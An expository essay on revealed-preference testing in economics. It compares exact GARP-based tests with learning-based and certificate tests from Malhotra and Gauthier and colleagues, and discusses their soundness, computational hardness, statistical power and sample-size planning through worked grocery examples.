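Malhotra and Gauthier et al. both call their alternatives to the exact test "one-sided". The term can mean several things, and what an analyst can conclude from a test depends on which meaning applies.

A test is one-sided in its mistakes about datasets if it never rejects data that a member of the class of preferences could have produced, but sometimes passes data that no member could have produced. An example is the test of weak separability that runs GARP once on all goods and once on the group of goods being tested for separability.

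It can also describe what the analyst may conclude about the person. She may be able to conclude that someone is outside the class, but never that he is inside it. Even the exact test has this limitation, as we saw with the bread and cheese shopper's first three receipts.

Some preferences outside the betweenness class may satisfy the tested restriction at every budget, and more data won't help the analyst detect any that do.

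Malhotra describes tests that make only one kind of mistake. He compares them to one-sided tests, but in ordinary statistics a one-sided test looks for a departure in one direction, such as a rise in blood pressure caused by a drug.

### A procedure that never rejects a member

Malhotra (2022), in *(Functional) Characterizations vs (Finite) Tests*, calls a test *sound* if it rejects a dataset only when no preference in the class rationalizes it. A test is *complete* if it passes a dataset only when some preference in the class rationalizes it. The exact test is both. Malhotra keeps soundness but replaces completeness with *asymptotic completeness*, which requires that, for every person whose preferences are outside the class, the probability of rejection approaches 1 as the number of randomly drawn budgets grows.

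The exact test rejects every dataset that any sound test rejects, so a sound test can be asymptotically complete only if the exact test is too. For some classes, no sound test is asymptotically complete. One example is the class of people whose demand functions are infinitely differentiable. A utility maximizer whose demand has a kink is outside this class, but any finite list of her purchases fits some member, so no sound test will reject her. Where Malhotra's procedure works, it can't reject anyone whom the exact test would pass on the same data, and its purpose is to avoid the exact test's computation.

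The procedure relies on certificates, which use revealed preference to limit what a person could choose at budgets the analyst hasn't observed. Two receipts from the bread and cheese shopper show how certificates can rule out homothetic preferences with no risk of error.

| Trip | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Income | Loaves | Wedges of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $8 | 6 | 2 |
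| 2 | $2 | $3 | $44 | 13 | 6 |

If she had $19 and both prices were $1, she could just afford the basket from trip 2, so she would buy something at least as good. The new basket must cost at least $44 at trip 2's prices, because her choice on that trip showed that she prefers what she bought to anything cheaper. If she buys c wedges and 19 − c loaves, the cost at those prices is 2(19 − c) + 3c = 38 + c, so c is at least 6. She therefore spends at most $13 of her $19 on bread, or 68%. On trip 1, at the same relative prices, she spent 75% on bread, and no homothetic preference allows both shares.

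A shopper with homothetic preferences can never fail this check, because her true purchases always lie within the range consistent with her receipts, however unrepresentative those receipts are. If there are too few receipts, the range is wide and the analyst has to wait for more.

In his general procedure, Malhotra applies the same reasoning to whole preferences. He measures the distance between two preferences by the share of pairs of bundles they rank differently.

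1. Draw a random budget and record the purchase.
2. Find the share of pairs that the purchases so far leave unranked. Any two preferences that rationalize the data can differ only on these pairs, so this share, called the *radius*, limits the distance between them.
3. Pick any preference that rationalizes the data and compute the restriction R for it.
4. Convert R into a distance γ(R), chosen so that any preference closer than γ(R) to a member of the class has a restriction value below R. The picked preference must then be at least γ(R) from every member.
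5. If γ(R) is larger than the radius, reject and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Suppose the radius is 4% and the picked preference is at least 3% from every member of the class. A member might still fit the data, so the analyst continues. If the radius later falls to 2% and the distance is still at least 3%, she can reject the class, because every preference that fits the data is within 2% of the one she picked and no member is that close.

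This argument doesn't involve probability, so it holds for every sample. An unlucky sample can only delay the decision, by keeping the radius large. The analyst can therefore check after every purchase without accumulating errors, whereas errors would accumulate in the 2024 version of the learning-based test, which ran in rounds.

If the person's preference is outside the class and the restriction is regular, the radius eventually falls below the distance between that preference and the class, and the procedure stops; otherwise, if the preference is in the class, it never stops. Suppose the analyst runs out of money but has found a member of the class that fits the data. If the person is a utility maximizer, his true preference is within the current radius of that member, so she can conclude that it is close to the class, but not that it is in the class.

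### What the guarantee depends on

The procedure is reliable only if the restriction is correct, and Malhotra's restriction for weak separability is wrong. He divides the goods into two groups and takes the share of an extra dollar spent on each. He states that if preferences are separable, the product of the two shares doesn't change with income.

A person with utility 2√x₁ + log x₂, where each good is its own group, has separable preferences. When both prices are $1, she buys (1, 1) with $2, (4, 2) with $6 and (9, 3) with $12. Between $2 and $6, she spends three quarters of the extra money on the first good and the rest on the second, so the product of the two shares is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.19. Between $6 and $12, it is 5/6 × 1/6, or about 0.14. The restriction therefore classifies a separable preference as non-separable.

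The restriction can also hold when preferences aren't weakly separable. The person who readily swaps tea for coffee spends fixed shares of her income at given prices, so the product is constant for the split {tea} and {coffee, bread}, although her preferences aren't separable that way. Gauthier and colleagues replaced this restriction with the Slutsky condition. The mistake doesn't affect the logic of the certificate procedure, but the procedure's guarantee doesn't apply to weak separability until it has a correct restriction and a valid γ.

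A rejection also depends on the assumption that more is better. In his later draft, Malhotra argues that without this assumption, any finite set of choices between pairs of bundles fits an additively separable utility function. A sound test of separability would then have to accept every such set of choices.

Malhotra's conclusion is false as stated. Suppose someone picks a cinema ticket over a concert ticket when each comes with 10 liters of petrol, but the concert ticket when each comes with 20 liters. No additively separable utility function explains both choices, whether or not she likes having more. The argument works if every bundle in the data contains a different amount of petrol and the choices don't form a cycle, because a utility function that depends only on petrol can then give the bundles any values. If an analyst draws bundles at random from a continuous range, their petrol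 quantities will differ with probability one, so the conclusion holds for data of this kind.

### Refutation without confirmation

Malhotra likens the difference between completeness and asymptotic completeness to one in the theory of computation. A set is *recursive* if some procedure always stops and correctly reports whether an item belongs to it. A set is *recursively enumerable* if some procedure stops for every item that belongs but may run forever on the others. For example, a computer can search for whole-number solutions to an equation by trying every possibility in turn. It stops if it finds a solution, but if there isn't one it may run forever, and no one can tell in the meantime whether a solution is about to appear. Similarly, the certificate procedure eventually stops if a person is outside the class but may run forever if they are inside it.

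Malhotra takes the comparison from a 2017 paper by Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya. According to *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024), their result is that an economist can restate some theories about things nobody observes, such as utility, by listing all their observable consequences. GARP can be written as such a list, which forbids certain cycles of two purchases, then of three, and so on without end. One violation refutes the theory, but data that satisfy a finite part of the list do not confirm it.

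In 2014, Chambers and co-authors related a theory's empirical content to statements that certain combinations of observations never occur. Finding a forbidden combination in a dataset is enough to reject the theory, but finding none doesn't show that none will turn up later.

The comparison is limited because Malhotra's procedure never stops collecting data. For a fixed list of purchases, a computer can always determine in a finite time whether a weakly separable preference fits, by trying every ranking of the group bundles, though this may take too long to be practical.

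### A contradiction in the later drafts

Gauthier and colleagues write in the conclusions of their 2024 and 2026 drafts that their tests "never reject a rationalizable dataset" but may pass one that isn't rationalizable. However, their theorems allow the test to reject a member of the class with probability up to δ. The proofs support the theorems, given a large enough sample and a restriction with the required properties, but they don't support the word "never" in the conclusions.

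The test can reject rationalizable data, as the first three receipts of the bread and cheese shopper show. They fit a homothetic preference, but they also fit her actual demand function, and the test rejects if the analyst's software returns that function. Three receipts are far too few for this test, but the same problem can arise in a large sample. If prices and incomes come from a short list of values, her income might by chance be eight times the price of bread on every trip in the sample.

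In this case the rejection is correct about the shopper, because her preferences aren't homothetic, but the dataset itself is consistent with homothetic preferences. A homothetic shopper who always spends three quarters of her money on bread would have produced the same receipts, and the analyst would have rejected her too.

The sentence in the conclusions describes neither test in the 2026 draft. The exact test never passes data that no member of the class could have produced, and the learning-based test can reject data that a member could have produced. The sentence does fit Malhotra's certificate procedure, so it may be left over from the earlier drafts. It also contradicts a correct statement in the same conclusions, where Gauthier and colleagues write that they obtain fast tests "by tolerating a small but controlled size".

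### What each result means

| | Exact test | Learning-based test |
|---|---|---|
| The test rejects | No member of the class could have produced the data. If the records are accurate, the person is outside the class. | The person is outside the class or the sample was unlucky. A member gets this result with probability at most δ. |
| The test passes | Some member could have produced the data. The person may still be outside the class. | A person at least ε outside the class gets this result with probability at most δ. It is possible that no member could have produced the data. |
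| The person is outside the class but within ε of it | Either result is possible, and a rejection is correct. | Either result is possible, and a rejection is correct. |

All the entries for the learning-based test assume that the analyst has the right L, γ and λ and a large enough random sample.

Gauthier and colleagues also prove a power guarantee for the exact test. With enough random purchases, it rejects anyone more than ε outside the class with probability at least 1 − δ. A pass would then be good evidence that the person is at least close to the class. But their proof assumes that every demand function in the class has Lipschitz constant L, and they apply the result to the standard Afriat inequalities, which don't impose L. Data that only a utility maximizer with extremely steep demand could have produced can satisfy those inequalities. The proof therefore establishes the guarantee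 for an exact test that also checks for steepness, but not for the ordinary GARP test.

### How many rejections are wrong

The chance that a rejected person is in the class depends on the test's size, its power, and the share of people tested who are in the class, so a size of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of rejections are wrong.

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 people, 900 of whom have preferences in the class. The test rejects 5% of members and 95% of outsiders. It then rejects 45 members and 95 outsiders, so 45 of the 140 rejections, or 32%, are wrong. The figure changes a lot with the share of members:

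| People in the class, out of 1,000 | Members rejected | Outsiders rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 900 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 990 | about 50 | about 10 | 84% |

With 900 members, the analyst would have to reduce δ to about 0.56% to keep wrong rejections to 5% of all rejections. An exact test makes no wrong rejections in any of these cases if the records are accurate.

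Passes look much more reliable in this example because it assumes that all 100 outsiders are at least ε from the class, so only 5 of the 860 people who pass are outsiders. If 50 of the outsiders are closer than that and the test rejects only 10% of those 50, about 48 outsiders pass instead of 5. The share of rejections that are wrong also rises to 46%, because the test catches fewer outsiders.

The 2024 draft mistakenly defines *δ-soundness* as a limit on the chance that rejected data are rationalizable, when its argument limits the chance of rejecting a member of the class. An analyst can't calculate the first chance without an estimate of how common the class is.

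### Why a fast test doesn't contradict NP-completeness

Echenique's theorem concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible list of purchases. The learning-based test has an easier task because its data come from random budgets, it is allowed to give either answer for people within ε of the class, and it is allowed to be wrong sometimes.

Malhotra explains the role of random data by comparing the order of events in the two setups. In the classical test, the data come first, and the analyst then checks whether any preference in the class could account for them. These data can be arbitrarily awkward, including lists of purchases that encode a logic puzzle. In the new setup, the person's preference comes first and the analyst then draws budgets at random, which is very unlikely to produce the exact prices that Echenique's construction needs.

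Allowing errors wouldn't be enough on its own to make a fast test possible. If a fast randomized test gave the right answer with high probability on every dataset, it could be used to solve every problem in NP with the same reliability. Most researchers believe this is impossible too.

Exempting near misses doesn't make the test tractable either if the data can be arbitrary. In 2001, Johan Håstad published a proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3SAT puzzles that have a solution from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than seven eighths of the clauses. Echenique's construction turns each clause into six purchases. For a puzzle of the second type, an analyst would have to discard at least one purchase from each of nearly an eighth of the clauses, or about 2% of all purchases, before the rest could fit weak separability. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish datasets that fit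 from datasets that miss by this much.

Tolerance helps when budgets are random and there is a limit on how fast demand can change. At a resolution of ε, a finite list of demand functions then approximates every member of the class, and the length of the list doesn't depend on the number of purchases. The analyst could reject the class if every function on the list misses at least one purchase by more than the approximation error. The running time of this test grows only in proportion to the number of purchases. With enough purchases from random budgets, the test would with high probability detect a person whose demand is more than ε outside the class.

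This crude test never rejects a member, so a fast test doesn't need a positive size. But the length of its list grows exponentially with the number of cells needed to cover the range of budgets. The learning-based test replaces the list with one fitted function and one restriction. For a fixed number of goods, this can reduce the dependence on 1/ε from exponential to polynomial, but the analyst has to accept some wrong rejections.

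### The parallel with property testing

Computer scientists have studied this kind of relaxation since the 1990s under the name *property testing*. A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points, some joined by lines. A graph is 3-colorable if three colors are enough to color its points so that no line joins two points of the same color. Deciding whether a graph is 3-colorable is NP-complete.

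In 1998, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron showed that telling 3-colorable graphs from those far from 3-colorable is much easier than deciding exactly whether a graph is 3-colorable. They counted a graph as far from 3-colorable if making it 3-colorable would require deleting more than a share ε of all possible lines between its points. Their method picks some points at random, tries every coloring of those points and rejects the graph if none works. The number of points it picks depends on ε and the acceptable error rate but not on the size of the graph, so the method takes no longer on a graph with a billion points than on one with a million.

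A 3-colorable graph always passes, because any part of it is also 3-colorable. If a graph is far from 3-colorable, a random sample of its points probably can't be colored with three colors, so the graph will probably fail. Graphs in between can pass or fail.

Random budgets correspond to the random points in the coloring method, and average demand error corresponds to the share of lines that must be removed. The closest match to that method is an exact test on a random sample of purchases, since both check the sample exactly and never reject a member of the class being tested, whereas the learning-based test can.

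How much the relaxation helps depends on how distance is measured. A large graph in which no point has more than ten lines contains only a tiny share of the lines that could exist. Measured against that total, every such graph is nearly 3-colorable, so the test has nothing to detect. In 2002, Andrej Bogdanov, Kenji Obata and Luca Trevisan instead measured distance against the number of lines such graphs can actually have. They proved that any test must then examine a number of lines proportional to the size of the graph. Average demand error can also hide violations, because it gives little weight to those at budgets the analyst rarely draws.

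### Is the hardness "knife-edge"?

Malhotra calls the hardness of testing weak separability "knife-edge" and attributes it to requiring a test to accept every dataset that fits and reject every one that doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues make a similar claim about smooth demand and link the computational problems to exact tests having size zero.

The GARP test is exact, has size zero and runs in polynomial time, so neither exactness nor size zero makes a test slow in itself. For weak separability, the comparison with a finite list has size zero and runs in time proportional to the number of purchases. Håstad's result shows that the hardness extends well beyond datasets that narrowly fail to fit, at least when nothing restricts how the data arise.

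For an experimenter who studies a few goods, knows how fast demand can change and can draw as many random budgets as she needs, the difficulty comes from requiring a correct answer for people whose preferences are very close to the class. That claim is much less accurate for someone with 600 receipts covering nine goods, who can't use the learning bound to exclude awkward cases.

Near misses may also be common in real data. Tiny recording errors could explain why many of the Spanish households fail weak separability, so many of them could be within a small ε of the class. The learning-based test has no guarantee about which answer it will give for households that close.

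## How many observations each test needs

A pass on an exact test means little if the shopper could hardly have failed it. When incomes rise every year and relative prices stay about the same, each year's budget may contain the whole of the previous one, and a person who spends all her money can't then violate GARP whatever she buys. Budgets that do cross can still be uninformative. Suppose a shopper spends $12 on each of two trips:

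| Trip | Price of bread | Price of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 |

She contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than four loaves when bread is cheap and fewer than four wedges when cheese is cheap. Most people buy more of whatever is cheap, so they would pass whether or not they maximize utility. To measure how weak this test is, the analyst has to say how a person who doesn't maximize utility would behave.

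### Random shoppers

In 1962, Gary Becker described consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, and Bronars later used such consumers to measure power. On the two trips above, a random shopper buys fewer than four loaves and fewer than four wedges each a third of the time, so the power is 1/9, or about 11%.

In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) calculated the power of GARP tests in two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a stranger at different exchange rates. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

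| Who makes the choices | Violate GARP, sharing experiment | Violate GARP, gambling experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random shoppers | 75% | 91% |
| Random shoppers with less extreme spending shares | 59% | 80% |
| Random shoppers centered on the average actual shares | 44% | 86% |
| Artificial people assembled from actual choices | 77% | 75% |
| The actual participants | 9% | 44% |

The top three rows are Bronars's own variants, and most researchers use the uniform one. That variant ignores where people actually choose. If budgets cross only where nobody chooses, random choices will often contradict each other, but real people's choices won't, however irrational those people are.

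### Using the choices people made

The fourth row uses a method that Andreoni and Miller introduced in 2002. For each budget, the analyst pools everyone's choices and draws one at random. The analyst then treats the drawn choices as those of one artificial person and runs the GARP test on them.

For example, suppose two people face the two budgets above. One prefers bread and the other prefers cheese:

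| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread lover | 10 loaves, 1 wedge | 5 loaves, 2 wedges |
| Cheese lover | 2 loaves, 5 wedges | 1 loaf, 10 wedges |

Neither the cheese lover nor the bread lover violates GARP. But an artificial person who makes the cheese lover's choice on trip 1 and the bread lover's on trip 2 violates it, because each basket would have cost only $9 on the other trip. This is one of four equally likely combinations, so the test's power is 25%, more than double its power against random shoppers.

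The method treats each person's choices on different budgets as unrelated. Nobody in the example switches from loving cheese to loving bread, so the 25% may reflect irrationality that doesn't exist. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also drew each choice mainly from people who had chosen similarly on the other budgets. In the sharing experiment, the share of artificial people who violated GARP fell from 73% to 15% as they made the matching stricter. No degree of strictness is objectively right, so the analyst gets a range instead of a single number.

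They also proposed an *Afriat power index*, which measures how close a consistent person came to a violation. It is the smallest factor by which the analyst would have to enlarge the budgets, when deciding what the person could have afforded, to produce a contradiction. For the cheese lover it is 1.75, because her trip 2 basket would have cost $21 on trip 1, when she had $12. For someone who buys 4.4 loaves and 3.8 wedges on trip 1, and the reverse on trip 2, it is only 1.05. Of the people in the sharing experiment who satisfied GARP, 83% had an index of 1.05 or less, so slightly stricter comparisons would have found violations in their choices. But one pair of budgets that cross near a person's choices is enough to produce a good score (an index near 1), even if all the others cross far away.

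### Comparing the pass rate with what chance would produce

In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by its pass rate minus its *area*, the share of all possible behavior that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything scores zero even though everyone passes. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied this measure to GARP, defining the area as the probability that a shopper choosing uniformly at random passes. Using household panel data, they found that the measure could greatly change how successful the theory looks.

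The percentages above give scores of 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for the sharing experiment and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for the gambling experiment. With only the two grocery trips, the theory's score would be at most 0.11, even if every shopper passed.

In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) address the same concern by making random behavior the null hypothesis of their test. A dataset with little power is then inconclusive rather than evidence for the theory.

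### A guarantee against everyone far enough away

Gauthier and colleagues prove a power guarantee for exact tests. With enough random budgets, it holds for every person whose demand has a known Lipschitz constant L and who is more than ε outside the class, so it doesn't require choosing one alternative.

The argument is short. With enough purchases, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every demand function with Lipschitz constant L that fits them is within ε of the person's own. No member of the class is that close to her, so no member fits the data, and the exact test rejects. (As the previous section explained, the exact test has to enforce L as well, which the ordinary GARP test doesn't do.)

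An analyst who already has n purchases can use the same relationship between n, ε and δ to find the test's guaranteed power, by fixing ε and solving for the smallest δ that the sample supports. She can also fix δ and solve for the smallest ε, the distance beyond which the test reliably detects outsiders.

The published learning bound hides a constant, so it can't supply actual numbers, but the argument that divided the budgets into cells can. Suppose bread and cheese always cost $1, incomes are uniform between $5 and $35, and purchases change by at most one unit per dollar of income. Every homothetic shopper meets this limit at these prices. To detect anyone more than ε = 0.5 units from homotheticity with 95% probability, the analyst needs 240 cells, and two bundles on the same budget can be up to 49.5 units apart. The required sample is

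49.5 × 240 / (0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 475,000 receipts.

With 100,000 receipts, the same formula guarantees only 76% power at ε = 0.5. At 95% power, the guarantee applies only to people whose preferences are more than about 1.1 units from the class.

The shopper who buys four loaves first is about 0.94 units from the nearest homothetic shopper, so 100,000 receipts don't guarantee 95% power against her. But if we assume that each budget has one best bundle, two receipts at different incomes are enough to reject homotheticity, because her spending shares differ between them. The guarantee requires so much data because it also covers shoppers who depart from homotheticity only in narrow income ranges, which a small sample could miss.

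### Simulations of the exact tests

Gauthier and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how many purchases the tests need in less extreme cases. They started with 500 Cobb-Douglas shoppers, each with randomly drawn spending shares on four goods. They then shifted some of each shopper's spending between goods 1 and 2 and between goods 3 and 4, by amounts that depended on prices and income. The shoppers still spent exactly their income, but their Slutsky matrices were no longer symmetric, so no utility function could explain their demand.

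The size of the deviation is the size of this asymmetry, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25. Prices were uniform between $0.01 and $10 and incomes between $1 and $6, which is more price variation than most real datasets contain and makes violations easier to find. For each deviation, the authors found the smallest number of purchases at which a test rejected at least 90% of the time, then fitted the line

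log n = intercept + slope × log(deviation).

The last two columns below come from putting the smallest and largest deviations into the fitted lines, assuming natural logarithms.

| Class tested | Intercept | Slope | Purchases at 0.02 | Purchases at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 2.6448 | −0.4573 | 84 | 27 |
| Homotheticity | 2.3719 | −0.0135 | 11 | 11 |
| Weak separability | 2.0862 | −0.3363 | 30 | 13 |
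| Expected utility | 0.7681 | −0.5589 | 19 | 5 |

The numbers for small deviations are rough. Two other curves the authors fitted to the same results for utility maximization imply 62 and 111 purchases at a deviation of 0.02, compared with 84 here.

The paper's claim that the required sample falls in the order of the rows is based on the intercepts, which correspond to a deviation of 1, four times the largest simulated. Within the simulated range, testing homotheticity always takes fewer purchases than testing weak separability, and below a deviation of about 0.05 it also takes fewer than testing expected utility.

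The authors suggest that choice data may often pass GARP partly because the test misses small deviations, and may often fail the expected utility test because it detects even tiny ones. The simulations support the general point that pass rates for different classes can't be compared without knowing the power of each test. With 30 purchases, for example, a shopper with a deviation of 0.02 would probably fail the expected utility test but could easily pass GARP.

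The simulations don't show how well the narrower tests detect the people they are meant to detect. Every simulated shopper violates utility maximization itself, so a test of separability can reject her without finding anything wrong with how she groups goods. For separability, the simulations also check only necessary conditions, because the exact test is hard to compute. Someone who maximizes a non-separable utility function never violates GARP on all goods, so these conditions can detect her only through her choices within a group. The earlier shopper whose taste for cinema and concert tickets depended on petrol passed both checks, and the simulations include no one like her.

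Repeating the exercise with a different pattern of deviations and with random recording errors gave similar curves. The run with errors shows that the tests still reject irrational shoppers. Recording errors can also make an exact test reject a perfectly rational shopper, but this run could not reveal that problem because none of the simulated shoppers was rational.

### Why the simulated samples are so much smaller

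With four goods and prices divided by income, the worst-case bound grows as the sixth power of 1/ε, ignoring logarithms. By this bound, reducing the deviation ε from 0.25 to 0.02 would multiply the required sample by almost four million. In the simulations, the same reduction multiplied the sample needed to test utility maximization by about three.

The bound, however, measures deviation by the average distance between bundles, while the simulations measure it by the asymmetry of the Slutsky matrix. A small asymmetry can go with a large change in purchases. According to the paper, some simulated purchases may be negative, which can happen only if the shift takes away more of a good than the shopper would have bought.

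The bound must also hold for every person and every distribution of budgets, whereas the simulations average over shoppers who all deviate in the same way. A test that rejects 90% of 500 such shoppers can still have much lower power against some of them. The small samples in the simulations therefore don't show that the bound is wrong, and an analyst can't assume that 84 purchases are enough to detect other kinds of deviation.

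### Simulations of the learning-based test

In the 2024 draft, Malhotra and his co-authors simulated the learning-based test with the almost ideal demand system. The deviation from homotheticity was the parameter β, which determines how a good's spending share changes with the logarithm of income. The deviation from separability was a parameter that links the spending share of a good in one group to the prices of goods in the other.

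| Deviation | Homotheticity: purchases | Statistic | Threshold | Separability: purchases | Statistic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 8.84 | 1 | 60 | 19.31 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 7.97 | 1 | 60 | 19.31 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 7.71 | 1 | 60 | 19.31 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 60 | 5.80 | 1 | 60 | 19.30 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 60 | 17.54 | 1 |

The test rejected in all ten cases, even with β at 0.00001, where doubling a person's income changes her spending share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But every simulated person was outside the class, so a procedure that rejected everybody would have produced the same result. The paper doesn't examine how often the test rejects people inside the class.

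The separability results are a reason to worry about this. When the deviation shrank by a factor of 10,000, the statistic fell by only 9%, which suggests that it would still be far above the threshold with no deviation at all. A likely cause is in the appendix, which states that the Slutsky terms between groups are zero for separable preferences in this family when spending shares don't depend on income, and uses the average size of those terms as the restriction. Cobb-Douglas preferences belong to this family and are separable, but their Slutsky terms, worked out earlier, are never zero. If the simulations used the restriction as printed, its value is positive even for people who are in the class.

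The simulations also skip the hardest part of the procedure, learning an unknown demand function. The appendix describes no step that fits a function to purchases. The simulations compute the restriction from the simulated person's own formula, and for homotheticity the restriction is just −β. A real analyst doesn't know this formula. An analyst who did, and who had error-free data, could solve for β from a few purchases.

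The sample sizes also don't show how much data the test needs. The paper multiplies the learning bound by 20, its own choice of constant. At ε = 1, ln(1/ε) is zero, so the part of the bound that depends on L and the number of goods disappears. This leaves 20 × ln(1/0.05), or about 60. A constant of 200 would have given about 600. The one case with 100 purchases has ε = 0.33 and δ = 0.016, and the same formula gives more than 700 for those values.

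### More goods, less power

Random shoppers satisfy GARP more often when they choose among more goods. The two grocery trips can be extended to more goods, with half of them costing $1 on trip 1 and $2 on trip 2, and the other half the reverse. A shopper then violates GARP only if, on each trip, she spends less than a third of her money on the goods that are cheap that day. With one cheap good and one expensive one, a random shopper spends that little on any given trip a third of the time. With ten of each, her random amounts average out, and she usually spends about half her money on the cheap goods.

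| Goods | Chance of spending under a third on cheap goods, per trip | Power with two trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, a May 2026 paper by Ian Crawford and Longye Tian, proves more generally that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behavior that violates GARP shrinks exponentially with the number of goods. The proof divides each price by the shopper's income and compares these adjusted prices between trips. Any cycle requires at least one basket to have been affordable on another trip where adjusted prices were higher on a simple average across goods. That basket must lean heavily towards the few goods that were cheaper on that other trip, and random baskets with many goods rarely do. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed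 limits and keep varying across goods as the number of goods grows.

In simulations where prices vary about as much as in the grocery records of 2,100 Denver households, more than 90% of random shoppers who make ten purchases satisfy GARP once there are nine goods, and more than 95% do once there are eleven. Adding purchases makes random shoppers less likely to pass, but the improvement is slow. The pass rate reaches 95% at 15 goods with 20 purchases, and at 20 goods with 50 purchases.

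Budgets with more similar relative prices cross more often, so the test loses power more slowly as goods are added. With 25 purchases, 90% of random shoppers passed at 14 goods. Halving the standard deviation of log prices raised that number to 42 goods. A design from a 2014 experiment by Choi and co-authors, which discards budgets that are small in every direction, also preserved more power. With 20 goods and 25 purchases, 60% of random shoppers passed under this design, compared with 99% under the grocery prices.

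Some experimenters instead set each new budget so that the person can just afford the bundle she picked last. This detected fewer random shoppers than drawing budgets independently. With ten goods and 20 purchases, 97% of random shoppers passed the test, compared with 77% for independent budgets. When relative prices vary a lot, the adjustment can move the next budget so far in or out that it crosses few of the others.

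These results concern shoppers who spread their money at random over all the goods. Real people concentrate their spending, so the test's power against a particular kind of irrational shopper could be higher or lower. But an analyst with ten receipts and 24 goods can conclude almost nothing from a GARP pass alone, since 99.96% of random shoppers would also pass.

### Planning a sample

An analyst can estimate power before collecting data by running the test on simulated choices. The simplest approach is to simulate shoppers who choose uniformly at random. R Documentation's *bronars* page describes an R function that simulates 1,000 such shoppers by default and reports the share who violate an axiom.

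A more realistic alternative comes from Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*. His imaginary consumer allocates only a fraction λ of her spending at random and the rest as a real person did. Before the main study, spending shares from a pilot or an earlier survey can stand in for the real person's. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

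1. Choose λ and the budgets.
2. For each budget, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for every good, take −ln u, and divide by the total to get random spending shares.
3. Mix the shares: (1 − λ) × pilot share + λ × random share.
4. Convert them to quantities by multiplying by total spending and dividing by each price.
5. Run the exact test on the resulting purchases.
6. Repeat many times and record the share of rejections. With 1,000 repetitions and power near 90%, the estimate is usually within two percentage points.

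The analyst can then increase the number of budgets until power reaches the target, and repeat this for several values of λ. Hjertstrand leaves it to the analyst to judge which λ is reasonable. He also offers a version in which the random shares average to the real person's, because ordinary random shares pull every good towards an equal share of spending.

The two grocery trips are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a shopper normally splits her money equally between bread and cheese, and the analyst uses each of the two budgets equally often. (GARP allows different choices from the same budget.)

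| Fraction of spending that is random | Power with two trips | Trips needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 34 |
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 70 |
| One third or less | 0% | No number is enough |

When a third of her spending is random, she always spends at least a third of her money on the cheap good, so her choices from these budgets can't contradict each other. If the goods cost $1 and $1.20 instead of $1 and $2, the budgets cross much closer to the baskets she buys, and 14 trips are enough. The contradictions the test then finds involve less wasted money, because the prices are so similar.

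For the learning-based test, the analyst should simulate consumers whose preferences belong to the class as well as consumers whose preferences don't, and fit a demand function to each simulated dataset without using the formula that generated it. The rejection rate among consumers in the class is then a partial check on the test's size, because size depends on the preferences in the class that the test rejects most often, and the analyst may not have simulated those. The 2024 simulations lacked this check.
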